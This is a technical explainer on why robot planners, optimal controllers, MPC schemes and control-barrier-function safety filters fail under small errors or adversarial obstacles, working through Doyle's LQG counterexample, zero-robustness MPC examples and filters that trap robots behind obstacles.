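Later studies have found harmful arrangements of obstacles for several other types of planner. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi (2023) searched for perception errors that would make two driving planners fail in simulation. The errors that worked were isolated, meaning similar inputs did not generally cause failures. Random testing is therefore likely to miss them, just as a randomly moving robot revealed little of the weakness in Loco and Fast-Planner.

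Planners that search a map can fail differently, by taking a needlessly long route. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that adds one false obstacle to the map of a robot using A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. In a simulated warehouse, journeys to 23 destinations took 36% longer on average. The attack delayed a real four-legged robot by about 10 seconds in a tunnel but hardly at all at a simple turn. The obstacle was never large enough to block every route, so A* could still find a way round, and the delay depended on the length of the detour.

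Szvoren and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which small physical changes to a robot's surroundings raised planners' failure rates to as much as 95%. Obstacles hidden from the robot's sensors raised collision rates to as much as 90%.

*Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attack on three planners for robot arms, all of which build paths from random samples. Five boxes with 5-centimetre sides, placed by the attack, reduced the success rate to zero in all nine combinations of planner and scene, with 500 runs in each. With five randomly placed boxes, the success rate stayed between 73% and 99%. The planners had only five seconds per attempt, so these failures do not prove that no path existed.

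In tests on a real arm, the planner found no path when there were three or five boxes, and the arm stopped safely. This type of planner checks each motion for collisions before adding it to the path, so it returns either a clear path or none. A trajectory optimiser starts with a complete path, so it always has one to return, even if that path runs through a wall. The robot will follow that path unless a separate check rejects it.

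## Optimal controllers that tiny errors can destabilise

The planners in the previous section failed when their optimisers returned a poor solution or ran out of time. A controller can fail even when its optimiser always finds the exact optimum, because the best controller for the model may work badly on a robot that differs slightly from the model.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the classic case, assumes that the robot's motion is linear in its state and command, that the cost is quadratic and that the disturbances are Gaussian noise. The best controller then has two parts, which the designer can compute separately. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a feedback law multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the command. Design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine had already exposed weaknesses in such controllers. In 1978, John Doyle proved by counterexample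 that LQG controllers have no guaranteed tolerance for error.

### Doyle's counterexample

The system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a sensor that measures only x₁. Leaving out the noise, it moves according to

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, and dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu,

where u is the command and m is the actuator's true strength divided by its strength in the model. The designer assumes that m = 1. Without control, both variables grow exponentially.

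The cost per unit of time is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Noise of intensity σ disturbs both variables equally, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal feedback law is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the estimates of x₁ and x₂, and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference between the measured and estimated x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

To test stability, suppose that every variable changes in proportion to e^(st). The motion dies away if s is negative and grows if s is positive. (If s is complex, its real part decides.)

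1. The system's equations give (s − 1)²x₁ = mu.
2. The filter and the feedback law together give u = −df(2s − 1)x₁ / [(s − 1)² + (d + f)s + df].
3. Combining the two, s must satisfy

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df] = 0.

If every solution decays, the left side is a product of factors of the form s + a and s² + bs + c, with a, b and c all positive. Every coefficient must then be positive too. Two of them depend on m, which gives two necessary conditions for stability:

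d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0, and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With f = d = 10 (q = σ = 60), the loop is unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong. If time is measured in seconds, an error doubles about every 16 seconds when the actuator is 2% too strong. The first condition fails if m is below 0.92, but a complete stability test shows that the loop is already unstable below about 0.93.

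With f = d = 100, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong destabilises the loop. Even when q and σ are small, f and d are greater than 4, so the controller never tolerates an actuator more than 6.25% too strong. In this system, lowering the penalty on commands or assuming more noise makes the controller more sensitive to errors, although engineers had often treated both as ways to make it less sensitive. Each of these controllers tolerates some error, but that tolerance can be arbitrarily small.

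### What full measurement guarantees

If sensors measured both variables exactly, the feedback law would act on the true state, and s would have to satisfy

s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0.

This loop is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f. With f = 10, it is stable at any actuator strength above 20% of the modelled value.

Such margins are typical of optimal feedback on a fully measured state. According to *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000), the loop in each command channel tolerates any increase in strength, a reduction of at least half and a phase shift of at least 60 degrees either way. A digital controller, which samples the state at intervals, only approaches these margins as its sampling rate rises. Robots with several actuators may need to meet extra conditions to have a guaranteed margin. According to *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings,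 2024), a margin is guaranteed only in a few cases, such as systems with a single command or with costs that weight each variable separately.

The weak point in Doyle's system is therefore the estimate. When the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the filter predicts the wrong motion and the feedback law acts on the wrong state. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. If the designer assumes that a very large disturbance enters through the actuator, instead of disturbing both variables equally, the filter relies less on the model and more on the measurements. With q = 1 and a fictitious noise intensity of one million, the loop is stable when the actuator has between about 0.52 and 6 times its modelled strength.

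The broader response was *robust control*, in which designers state how far the real robot may differ from the model, then look for a controller that works for every robot within that range. Doyle's result also matters for MPC, because an MPC controller with a linear model can behave exactly like an LQG controller when it acts on a Kalman filter's estimates and no constraint is active. A stability proof that assumes perfect measurements does not cover this case.

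### An MPC scheme with no robustness at all

Constraints can make MPC even more fragile than Doyle's controllers, even without state estimation. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, showed that some MPC schemes are stable when the model is exact, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the system away from its target even though the optimiser still has an acceptable plan at every step. This can happen when the state is constrained, or when the horizon is short and every plan must meet a terminal condition.

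A small system shows how a short horizon causes this. Its target is (0, 0), and |x| = √(x₁² + x₂²) is its distance from the target. The command u lies between 0 and 1, and the next state is

x₁′ = (1 − u)x₁, and x₂′ = u|x|.

Each step costs |x|². The planner has a horizon of two, and every plan must end exactly at the target.

1. If x₁ is not zero, only one plan works, which is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first command leads to (0, |x|) and the second to the target.
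2. If x₁ is zero, u = 0 leads to the target at once.

A system that matches the model therefore reaches the target in at most two steps, and never moves further away on the way there.

Now suppose an adversary adds a tiny amount ε to x₁ after every step. The system starts at (ε, 1), and the controller applies u = 1. The model predicts a move to (0, |x|), but the system ends up at (ε, |x|). Since x₁ is still not zero, the controller replans and applies u = 1 again, so it never applies the u = 0 that would take the system to the target. The square of the distance to the target grows by ε² at every step, however small ε is.

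A false sensor reading has the same effect without any physical push. If the true state is (0, 1) but the sensor always reports x₁ as ε, the controller keeps applying u = 1 and the state stays at (0, 1) forever.

The failure comes from a jump in the value function. When x₁ is zero, the lowest cost of reaching the target is |x|², and otherwise it is 2|x|². The optimal plan from (0, 1) applies u = 0 throughout. From (ε, 1), the same plan would miss the target by only ε, but the constraint requires reaching the target exactly, so the optimiser has to switch to a plan with twice the cost.

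### One more step of horizon

A horizon of three removes the jump. From (ε, 1), the planner can now choose the commands 0, 1 and 0, which lead to (ε, 0), then (0, ε), then the target. This costs barely more than the best plan from (0, 1). The best first command is

u = x₁² / (x₁² + |x|²),

if the planner also uses this formula to break the tie that arises when x₂ is zero. It reduces the distance to the target by at least 29% at every step. If the adversary then shifts the state by at most w at each step, the distance after k steps satisfies

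|x(k)| ≤ 0.71^k |x(0)| + 3.5w.

A shift of 0.001 per step can therefore keep the system no farther than 0.0035 from the target in the long run, whereas with the two-step horizon the same shift could keep the system 1 or more away.

This inequality is an example of *input-to-state stability*, which Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, calls the main ingredient of robust stability. In general, a system is input-to-state stable if

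|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

The function β measures the effect of the starting state and falls to zero as k grows. The function γ is continuous and increasing, and is zero when there is no disturbance. Small disturbances can therefore leave only a small lasting error, and if the disturbances shrink to zero, so does the error.

### When constraints make the cost jump

Rawlings gives a simpler example of how a constraint can make the lowest cost jump. Suppose the controller may always choose a command u between 1 and 3. When a state variable x is between −1 and 0, it may also choose any command between x and −x. This second range narrows to the single command 0 as x rises to 0, and disappears when x is positive. If the cost is u², the lowest cost is 0 at x = 0, but it is 1 for any positive x, however small, because the smallest command allowed is then 1.

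A mobile robot can face the same situation at a gap between two obstacles. It may have just enough time to get through the gap within its planning horizon, but if it starts a centimetre further back, it does not, and the best acceptable plan is a long detour.

Ordinary limits on a linear system do not cause such jumps. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) credits *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) with showing that MPC is robust when the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and every constraint is a linear inequality. The warehouse cart fits this description if its only limits are on position, speed and acceleration. It no longer fits when there is a pallet in the middle of the floor, because linear limits that must all hold cannot exclude the pallet and still let the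 cart pass on both sides.

Kuntz and Rawlings also credit Grimm and colleagues with proving that MPC has some robustness if its value function is continuous. The command can still jump in that case. If two routes have equal costs, a tiny change of position can switch the best command from left to right while hardly changing the lowest cost. MPC is then still robust to some errors, but possibly only very small ones.

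### Held between left and right

*Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) shows that little robustness is possible when a robot has to pass an obstacle. The argument covers every controller whose command depends only on the current measurement, including those that don't optimise anything.

Let L be the set of positions from which the robot passes the obstacle on the left, and R the set from which it passes on the right. Together, L and R cover the ground in front of the obstacle, so they meet at a boundary. Let δ be the longest distance the robot can move in one step. An adversary who knows the robot's program and true position can keep the robot near the boundary as follows.

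1. Suppose the robot is at p, in L, within δ of the boundary. Some position z in R is then less than δ away.
2. The adversary makes the sensors report z, an error smaller than δ. The robot makes the move that it would make at z.
3. From z, that move would lead to another position in R, because a robot that is going to pass on the right is still going to pass on the right one step later.
4. From p, the same move leads to a position that is either in R or in L. If it is in R, the robot has crossed the boundary during the step and is still within δ of it. If it is in L, it is less than δ from the position in R that the robot would have reached from z, so the boundary lies between the two.

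The robot ends every step within δ of the boundary, and the adversary can repeat the attack indefinitely. The robot either stays on the wrong side of the obstacle or runs into it.

At 1 metre per second with a new measurement every 10 milliseconds, δ is 1 centimetre. Measuring every millisecond reduces it to 1 millimetre, so smaller errors are enough for the adversary. Faster sampling has no such drawback when a robot only has to reach one target on open ground. Tuna and colleagues give a simple controller for that task that keeps the robot's final distance from the target proportional to the largest measurement error, however often it samples.

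The argument also applies to a robot that may go to either of two targets. A similar boundary arises for a pendulum that a controller can swing upright in either direction.

### Remembering the previous decision

A robot can escape the boundary by committing to one side. The simplest way is to carry out several commands before measuring again, which takes the robot well away from the boundary but also makes it slower to react when something really changes.

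Tuna and colleagues propose a compromise in which the controller measures at every step but remembers its last plan:

1. Find the best plan for the measured state, and call its cost V.
2. Find the best plan that begins with the next M commands already in memory, and call its cost W.
3. Keep to the remembered commands if W is at most μV, where μ is a number greater than 1. Otherwise, switch to the new plan.
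4. Apply the first command and store the next M.

With μ = 1.4, if the best new plan has a cost of 10, the robot keeps a stored plan with a cost of 13 but drops one with a cost of 15. Small measurement errors near the boundary change the two costs only slightly, so they no longer reverse the decision.

A simulation tested this with an obstacle that moved sideways to block a vehicle. With standard MPC, the vehicle set off to the right and the obstacle followed one step behind. The left route then became shorter, so the vehicle turned back, and it never reached its target. With M = 5 and μ = 1.4, the vehicle kept going right and got past the obstacle.

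Another version stores only the robot's chosen side and switches when that side's cost exceeds μ times the other's. Tuna and colleagues tested it on a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and can steer only up or down at the same speed. A wall one unit high lies 1.5 units ahead, centred on the middle of the track. The measured height contains a random error of up to 0.8. A vehicle heading down switches only when its measured height is at least ½ ln μ above the centre, and one heading up switches only when it is at least that far below. The two switching lines are therefore ln μ apart. The table gives the number of crashes in 50,000 runs for three sampling intervals.

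| Distance between switching lines | Interval 0.1 | Interval 0.01 | Interval 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard MPC) | 5,110 | 5,927 | 6,125 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 2,549 | 2,638 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 241 | 298 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standard MPC crashed in 10% to 12% of runs even though the errors were random, so this failure does not require an adversary. Faster sampling also increased its average number of direction changes per run from 2.6 to 263.

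Noise of at most half the distance between the lines cannot make the vehicle reverse a switch it has just made. When it switches to going down, its true height must already be below the centre, and as it moves further down, no error of that size can make it appear to be above the upper line. If the vehicle starts far enough from the wall, such noise cannot make it crash, however fast it samples. The errors in the last row of the table reached 0.8, slightly more than the 0.75 (half of 1.5) that this guarantee covers.

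The drawback is that, with μ = 1.4, a robot may stick to a plan that scores up to 40% worse than the best one on the controller's own objective. With a very large μ, it may ignore a real change, such as a newly blocked route. Tuna and colleagues warn that, when the controller remembers a whole plan, a larger μ or M does not always make it more robust.

### Why ordinary MPC often tolerates small errors

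These failures do not mean that every MPC controller needs a special design. A controller is *inherently robust* if it tolerates small disturbances although its designer ignored them. Allan and colleagues proved that MPC has this property under the following conditions:

- The model and the costs are continuous.
- The cost of a step grows with the distance from the target and the size of the command.
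- Every plan must end in a region around the target, defined as the states whose terminal cost is below some limit.
- Inside that region, a known backup controller reduces the terminal cost at each step by at least the cost of that step.
- The commands have hard limits, but the state does not.

The proof does not require the optimiser to find the best plan. Before each optimisation, the controller builds a *warm start*, which is a plan that it can already use:

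1. It takes the previous plan, removes the command it has just applied and adds one command from the backup controller at the end.
2. If the robot has moved exactly as predicted, the new plan ends inside the region with room to spare, because the backup controller has reduced the terminal cost.
3. A small enough disturbance shifts the end of the plan by less than that spare room. The warm start therefore still meets every constraint.
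4. Its cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken, apart from a small change due to the disturbance. Away from the target, the reduction is larger than the change, so the robot keeps making progress.

The optimiser only has to return a plan whose cost is no higher than the warm start's and, very close to the target, also no higher than the terminal cost of the present state. If time runs out, the controller can apply the warm start. This gives *suboptimal MPC* a guarantee that the drones in the previous section lacked. The previous plan also provides some of the memory that Tuna and colleagues recommend, since an optimiser that only makes small adjustments to a path seldom moves it to the other side of an obstacle.

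The two-step example violates the third condition because its plans must end at a single point. Letting them end anywhere in a region around the target would have allowed for an error of ε.

The theorem guarantees that some positive limit on the disturbances exists, but gives no practical figure for it. Allan and colleagues note that the limit may shrink as the set of starting states grows. The result is therefore compatible with the boundary argument, in which a robot is robust only to errors of less than a centimetre. Tube MPC instead starts from a stated bound on the disturbances and plans with enough clearance for any disturbance within that bound.

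### Obstacles as soft constraints

The last condition is a serious restriction for robots, because an obstacle is a constraint on the state. If the best path just grazes a pallet, a small push can make the rest of the plan pass through the pallet's edge, and the warm start is no longer acceptable. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright had earlier proved robustness with hard state constraints in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, but only by assuming that every acceptable plan from one state has a similar acceptable plan from each nearby state. A gap that the robot can only just reach can break this assumption.

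Allan and colleagues instead allow a plan to violate a state constraint but penalise the violation. If the penalty is large enough, the optimiser selects such a plan only when no other exists. The controller then always has a command to apply, and can bring the robot back to acceptable states over the next few steps. A designer can also enlarge the obstacles in the model so that a small violation does not cause a collision. Where even a small violation is intolerable, the robot still needs an emergency routine, because a disturbance may leave it with no safe plan.

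*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) instead lets the optimiser plan from a state near the measured one, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. When no acceptable plan starts from the measured state, the controller uses one that starts from a nearby state. This makes the value function continuous and gives input-to-state stability for disturbances of any size. The main result applies to systems that are stable without control, because limited commands cannot always stabilise an unstable system after an arbitrarily large disturbance. The controller also does not guarantee that the robot will respect its constraints.

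*Economic MPC* minimises something other than the distance to a target, such as the cost of running a plant. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) gives conditions on the terminal cost and constraint under which these controllers also tolerate small disturbances. Standard design methods can satisfy these conditions.

### A jump that does no harm

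A discontinuous value function does not always make a controller fragile. Allan and colleagues give an example with one state variable, which moves according to

x′ = x[5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)],

where u lies between 0 and 1. Each step costs x² + 10u, the terminal cost is 10x², and every two-step plan must end within 0.5 of the target at zero.

From any positive state up to about 0.655, the system can coast with u = 0 and end close enough to the target. From slightly further away, coasting leaves it just too far from the target. The only acceptable plans first push the state out to at least 3.41, from where it coasts back to within 0.5 in one step. The lowest cost jumps from about 3.3 to 23.

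The controller is still robust. After its first command, the predicted state is always either below 0.586 or above 3.41. The value function jumps at 0.655 and about 3.05, so a disturbance of less than about 0.07 cannot bring the state back to a jump. In the two-step example that failed, the first command put the state exactly on the line where the value function jumps, so any disturbance could push it off. Although this controller is robust, moving the state from 0.65 to 0.66 still multiplies the cost by about seven.

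Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied a harder case, in which the value function jumps arbitrarily close to the target:

x₁′ = x₁ + u, and x₂′ = x₂ + u³.

No continuous feedback law can stabilise this system. The command has to be negative when both variables are positive, and positive when both are negative. A continuous command would pass through zero somewhere in between, and the system would stop there.

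With a horizon of three and the requirement that plans end exactly at the target, MPC does stabilise it. The value function jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, where three equal commands of −x₁/3 reach the target. For positive x₁, no similar plan reaches the target from just below the curve. But after one step, the predicted state always satisfies x₂ ≥ x₁³/4 if x₁ is positive and x₂ ≤ x₁³/4 if x₁ is negative, which keeps it away from the jump. At x₁ = 1, for example, the predicted x₂ is at least 0.25, while the jump is at about 0.11.

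The gap shrinks to about 0.00014 at x₁ = 0.1, so near the target even a small disturbance can carry the state across the jump. The harm is limited because the value function approaches zero there, and the jump shrinks with it. Allan and Rawlings generalised this into a theorem that a controller of this kind is robust if its first command always leads to a set of states separated from the jumps. The separation may shrink only as the state approaches the target. They add that this condition is difficult to check for a given controller.

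### When the model is wrong but the target is still an equilibrium

Input-to-state stability guarantees only that the robot ends up within a distance of its target that depends on the disturbance. Sometimes a robot with an inaccurate model still converges exactly to its target, which Kuntz and Rawlings call *strong stability*.

Their first example is a vehicle on a track. A command u, limited to between −1 and 1, moves the vehicle from position x to x + mu in one step. As in Doyle's example, m is the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength. Each step costs ½(x² + u²), and the terminal cost is ½x². With a horizon of two steps, the optimal command is −0.6x, cut off at −1 and 1. Near the target, each step multiplies the position by 1 − 0.6m, so the vehicle converges whenever m is between 0 and 10/3. The actuator can therefore be more than three times as strong as the model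 assumes.

If m is 4, a vehicle that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and −2 forever. The limit on the command keeps the error from growing further. If m is negative, meaning the motor is wired backwards, the vehicle keeps moving away from the target.

This vehicle tolerates far more than Doyle's system, but it has a perfect sensor and does not drift without control. Kuntz and Rawlings proved a more general result for quadratic costs. MPC converges exactly to its target, at an exponential rate, if the mismatch is small enough and leaves the target an equilibrium, and if the robot's motion varies smoothly with the state, the command and the mismatch. They also require a terminal region and backup controller like those of Allan and colleagues, and again allow no hard constraints on the state. They applied the theory to a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with errors from discretisation,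 unmodelled dynamics and wrongly estimated parameters. Another of their examples, with a different cost and a motion that does not vary smoothly, is robust but does not converge exactly.

A path-planning robot often meets the equilibrium condition, because zero speed keeps it at its destination however strong its motors are. A drone with an unknown load does not, because it needs more thrust to hover than its model predicts. Its controller must also estimate the missing thrust, and the drone converges exactly only if the load eventually stays constant and the estimate becomes accurate.

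## Safety filters that leave a robot stuck

A safety filter changes each of a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the robot in a safe set. Filters are attractive because engineers can design them separately from the controller. But a controller that reaches its target from every starting state may no longer do so with a filter added. The robot may stop permanently behind an obstacle, or reach a state where no command satisfies the filter.

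### The nearest safe command

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The definition in Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, covers any robot whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The function h qualifies if, at every safe state, some command satisfies

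∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = ch for a positive number c. Then h can fall no faster than ch per second, so it never drops below h(0)e^(−ct) and the robot never crosses the boundary. The inequality allows almost any command when the robot is far from the boundary, but at the boundary it rules out every command that would reduce h.

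The filter receives the *nominal command* k(x), which the original controller would have sent, and finds the u that minimises ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the nominal command already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged.

The filter is greedy. It minimises only the change to the current command, and neither its objective nor its constraint includes the goal. If stopping is the smallest safe change, the robot stops, and because nothing has changed a moment later, it stays stopped.

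### Stuck behind a pillar

In one example, a robot sets its own velocity directly. Its goal is at the origin, and a pillar with a 1-metre radius stands at (3, 0). The nominal velocity is (−x, −qy), with q > 0, and would bring the robot to the goal from anywhere if the pillar weren't there. The barrier function is h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1.

At (4, 0), on the far side of the pillar from the goal, the nominal velocity is 4 metres a second straight into the pillar. Here h is zero, so the filter must remove all motion towards the pillar. Stopping changes the command by 4 metres a second. Moving sideways at 1 metre a second would be just as safe and would start the robot around the pillar, but it changes the command by √17, or about 4.12. The filter chooses the smaller change, so it stops the robot.

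Mestres and colleagues proved that a filter creates new equilibria only at points on the boundary of the safe set where the nominal motion points straight into the obstacle, so that the filter cancels all of it. For this robot, the nominal velocity at such a point must equal δ∇h for some negative δ. At (4, 0), ∇h is (2, 0) and δ is −2. For robots with other dynamics, g and any weights in the filter's objective determine which direction counts as "straight". The point must be on the boundary because h does not change at an equilibrium, so when the filter is active, the inequality reduces to α(h) = 0, which means h = 0.

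Whether (4, 0) is a trap depends on what happens beside it. Let t be the robot's angle around the pillar, measured at the pillar's centre from the direction of (4, 0). The filter removes the inward part of the nominal velocity and leaves the part along the surface, so t changes at the rate

sin(t) × (3 + (1 − q)cos(t)).

With q = 1, the rate is 3 sin(t), so the robot moves away from t = 0 on either side. This point is a saddle, so noise frees the robot. If the robot starts a millimetre to one side, it slides round the pillar and leaves the surface after about 2.6 seconds.

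With q = 5, the rate is sin(t)(3 − 4cos(t)). For small t, the rate has the opposite sign to t, so the robot returns to (4, 0) from either side. The rate changes sign where cos(t) = 3/4, at about 41 degrees, so any robot on the surface within that angle of (4, 0) slides back and stays there. A steady sideways push shifts the resting point, but frees the robot only if the push adds more than about 0.27 metres a second.

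Robots that start far from the pillar can also get stuck. The nominal velocity shrinks y five times as fast as x, so robots from a wide area converge on the line through the pillar and the goal. If the filter acts only very close to the surface, a robot that starts at x = 6 ends up at (4, 0) whenever its y is between about −6.9 and 6.9.

For a pillar of radius r centred at (d, 0), the trap exists when (q − 1)r > d. A designer who chose q = 3 would see no trap in tests with the original pillar, but an adversary could create one by replacing that pillar with a pillar of radius 2.

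Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed such a trap at a round obstacle with a related controller. One of their simulated robots started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), and still got stuck. They explain why the stuck point is stable by comparing curvatures. In the pillar example, the nominal velocity follows the steepest descent of V = ½(x² + qy²). The contour of V through (4, 0) has curvature q/4, and the pillar's surface has curvature 1. When the contour bends more sharply than the surface, V rises along the surface on both sides of the point, so a robot descending V cannot leave. Only the direction along the surface matters, although their theorem as printed requires an inequality of this kind in every direction, which their own example does not satisfy.

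### Why a filter cannot avoid every such point

No adjustment can bring every robot to the goal if the motion depends continuously on the starting position. If robots started in a closed ring around the pillar, neighbours would stay close together for any fixed length of time. For all of them to reach the goal, the ring would have to shrink to a small cluster there, which it cannot do without crossing the pillar, so at least one robot must fail to arrive. Potential fields have unavoidable equilibria for the same topological reason.

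Mestres and colleagues also counted the new equilibria for motion in a plane, assuming that each is either stable or a saddle. A single bounded obstacle always produces one more saddle than stable points. The pillar has one saddle when q = 1. When q = 5, it has a stable point at (4, 0) and two saddles, 41 degrees to either side. If the safe set is instead a bounded region without holes, such as an empty room, there are as many saddles as stable points, possibly none.

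A safety filter can leave a robot stuck even in a room with no obstacles. In one of their examples, the robot again sets its own velocity, and the safe set is a disc with a radius of about 3.16 centred at (0, 2). The nominal velocity is (−5x + 8y, −2x + 3y), which would bring the robot to the origin from any starting point if there were no walls. At (3, 3), on the wall, this velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out of the disc, so the robot stops there, at a stable equilibrium. The straight line from (3, 3) to the goal lies entirely within the safe set, but the nominal controller follows a curved path that first moves away from the goal.

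Robots with only one command can have fewer traps. For linear systems with two state variables and one command, Mestres and colleagues proved that a filter adds no equilibria if the safe region has a smooth boundary that every straight line outwards from the goal crosses exactly once. A round obstacle adds only a saddle point if a valid barrier function exists. But they also constructed a hook-shaped obstacle and a system of this type for which every linear nominal controller leaves a stable trap at the same point, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

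### Circling for ever, or running away

In three dimensions, a filtered robot can also keep moving without reaching its goal. In another example from Mestres and colleagues, a ball of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0, 0) and the goal is at the origin. The nominal motion reduces the first coordinate at a rate of 1 per second and the other two at a rate of 6, and rotates the robot around the first axis at 1 radian per second.

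The points on the far side of the ball whose first coordinate is 2.4 form a ring. At each of them, the nominal motion apart from the rotation points straight into the ball. The filter cancels that part and leaves the rotation, so a robot on the ring circles it for ever, about once every 6.3 seconds. This is a *limit cycle*, and changing h or α does not remove it. But the ring repels robots that are slightly off it, much as the two saddles on the pillar do, so few robots would circle for long by chance. Those on one side of the ring slide round the ball to the goal, and those on the other spiral into a stable trap at (3, 0, 0). In a plane, a large enough c rules out limit cycles.

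The state can also grow without limit. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂, and the command u sets the rate of change of x₂. Without constraints, the nominal command −4x₁ − 3x₂ brings both variables to zero from any starting state. Now add the constraint x₂ ≥ −1. Once x₁ exceeds 1, its rate of change is at least x₁ − 1, which is positive, so no command that satisfies the constraint can stop x₁ from growing.

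The filter in this example works as designed and keeps x₂ above −1 throughout. The fault is in the choice of safe set, which does not limit x₁. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer commands than state variables has some constraint with this effect. If the unsafe region is bounded, as an ordinary obstacle is, a large enough c keeps every path that starts in a given bounded area from growing without limit. For linear systems with one linear constraint, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the filtered system has unwanted equilibria, has unbounded paths, or still converges to its goal from every starting point.

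### When no command satisfies the filter

A safety filter that ignores a car's momentum may have no solution when one is needed, because a car cannot stop instantly the way a robot that directly sets its own velocity can.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A designer who ignores speed might take h to be the distance d to the lorry. This h changes at the rate −v, where v is the car's speed, so the barrier inequality becomes

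v ≤ cd.

The car's acceleration does not appear in the inequality. With c = 2, the inequality holds until the car is 5 metres from the lorry, so the filter changes nothing before then. After that, no acceleration can satisfy the inequality, because braking takes time to reduce the speed. Even if the car brakes fully at 5 metres, it hits the lorry at about 7 metres a second.

Strictly speaking, d is not a control barrier function for this car, since the definition requires a suitable command at every safe state. A valid choice is

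h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the maximum braking. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. When it reaches zero, the inequality requires full braking, which the car can deliver. For robots with more complicated motion, reachability analysis can compute a similar safe set.

The guarantee then depends on b. If a wet road reduces the braking from 5 to 4, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. A car that starts braking with 10 metres left hits the lorry at about 4.5 metres a second, although its filter found a solution at every step until the braking fell below 5.

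With several obstacles, the barrier inequalities can conflict even if the commands are unlimited. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) shows that its quadratic program has a solution at every safe state if there is only one barrier function, or if the robot stands still when its command is zero. In the second case, the zero command satisfies every barrier inequality, so stopping is always a safe option, which is also why the robot can get stuck. A car driving between two lorries keeps moving when its command is zero, and it may have no command that satisfies both inequalities. It may have to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more to avoid the lorry ahead, and at 2 or less to avoid the one behind.

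Reis and Aguiar's theorem assumes no limit on the size of the command, so it does not cover a car with weak brakes. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) lists combining several barriers with bounded commands as an open problem. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the robot does when the solver finds no solution. A soft constraint, as in MPC, always gives the robot a command but may let it leave the safe set.

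### Robinson's counterexample

Even if the program always has a solution, the command may be extremely sensitive to the state. Standard safety proofs assume that the controller is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that for every state there is a number L such that the commands at any two states near it differ by at most L times the distance between those two states.

Mestres and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that gave the general form of an optimisation-based controller, present a counterexample by Robinson in which a well-behaved program breaks this assumption. The state is (x₁, x₂), and the controller chooses the four numbers u₁ to u₄ that minimise ½‖u‖² subject to

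u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1, and u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂.

The cost and constraints are smooth, the cost is strongly convex, and at every state some command satisfies all four constraints with some margin.

1. When x₂ is zero, the best command is (0, 0, 1, 0), so u₄ is zero.
2. When x₂ rises above zero, this command misses the last constraint by x₂. If x₁ is positive and x₂ is at most x₁²/2, the cheapest remedy is to raise u₄ alone, to x₂/x₁.
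3. Compare the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2) for a small positive s. They are s²/2 apart, and their values of u₄ differ by s/2.
4. The change in the command is therefore 1/s times the change in the state. This ratio has no upper limit as s approaches zero, so no single L works near the origin.

At s = 0.01, for example, the states differ by 0.00005 and the commands by 0.005, a hundred times as much.

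Without the Lipschitz property, the equations of motion may allow several paths from the same starting state. For example, if dy/dt = √y and y starts at 0, y can stay at 0 forever or grow as t²/4. If a robot's equations behave like this, the robot can follow a different path from its simulation.

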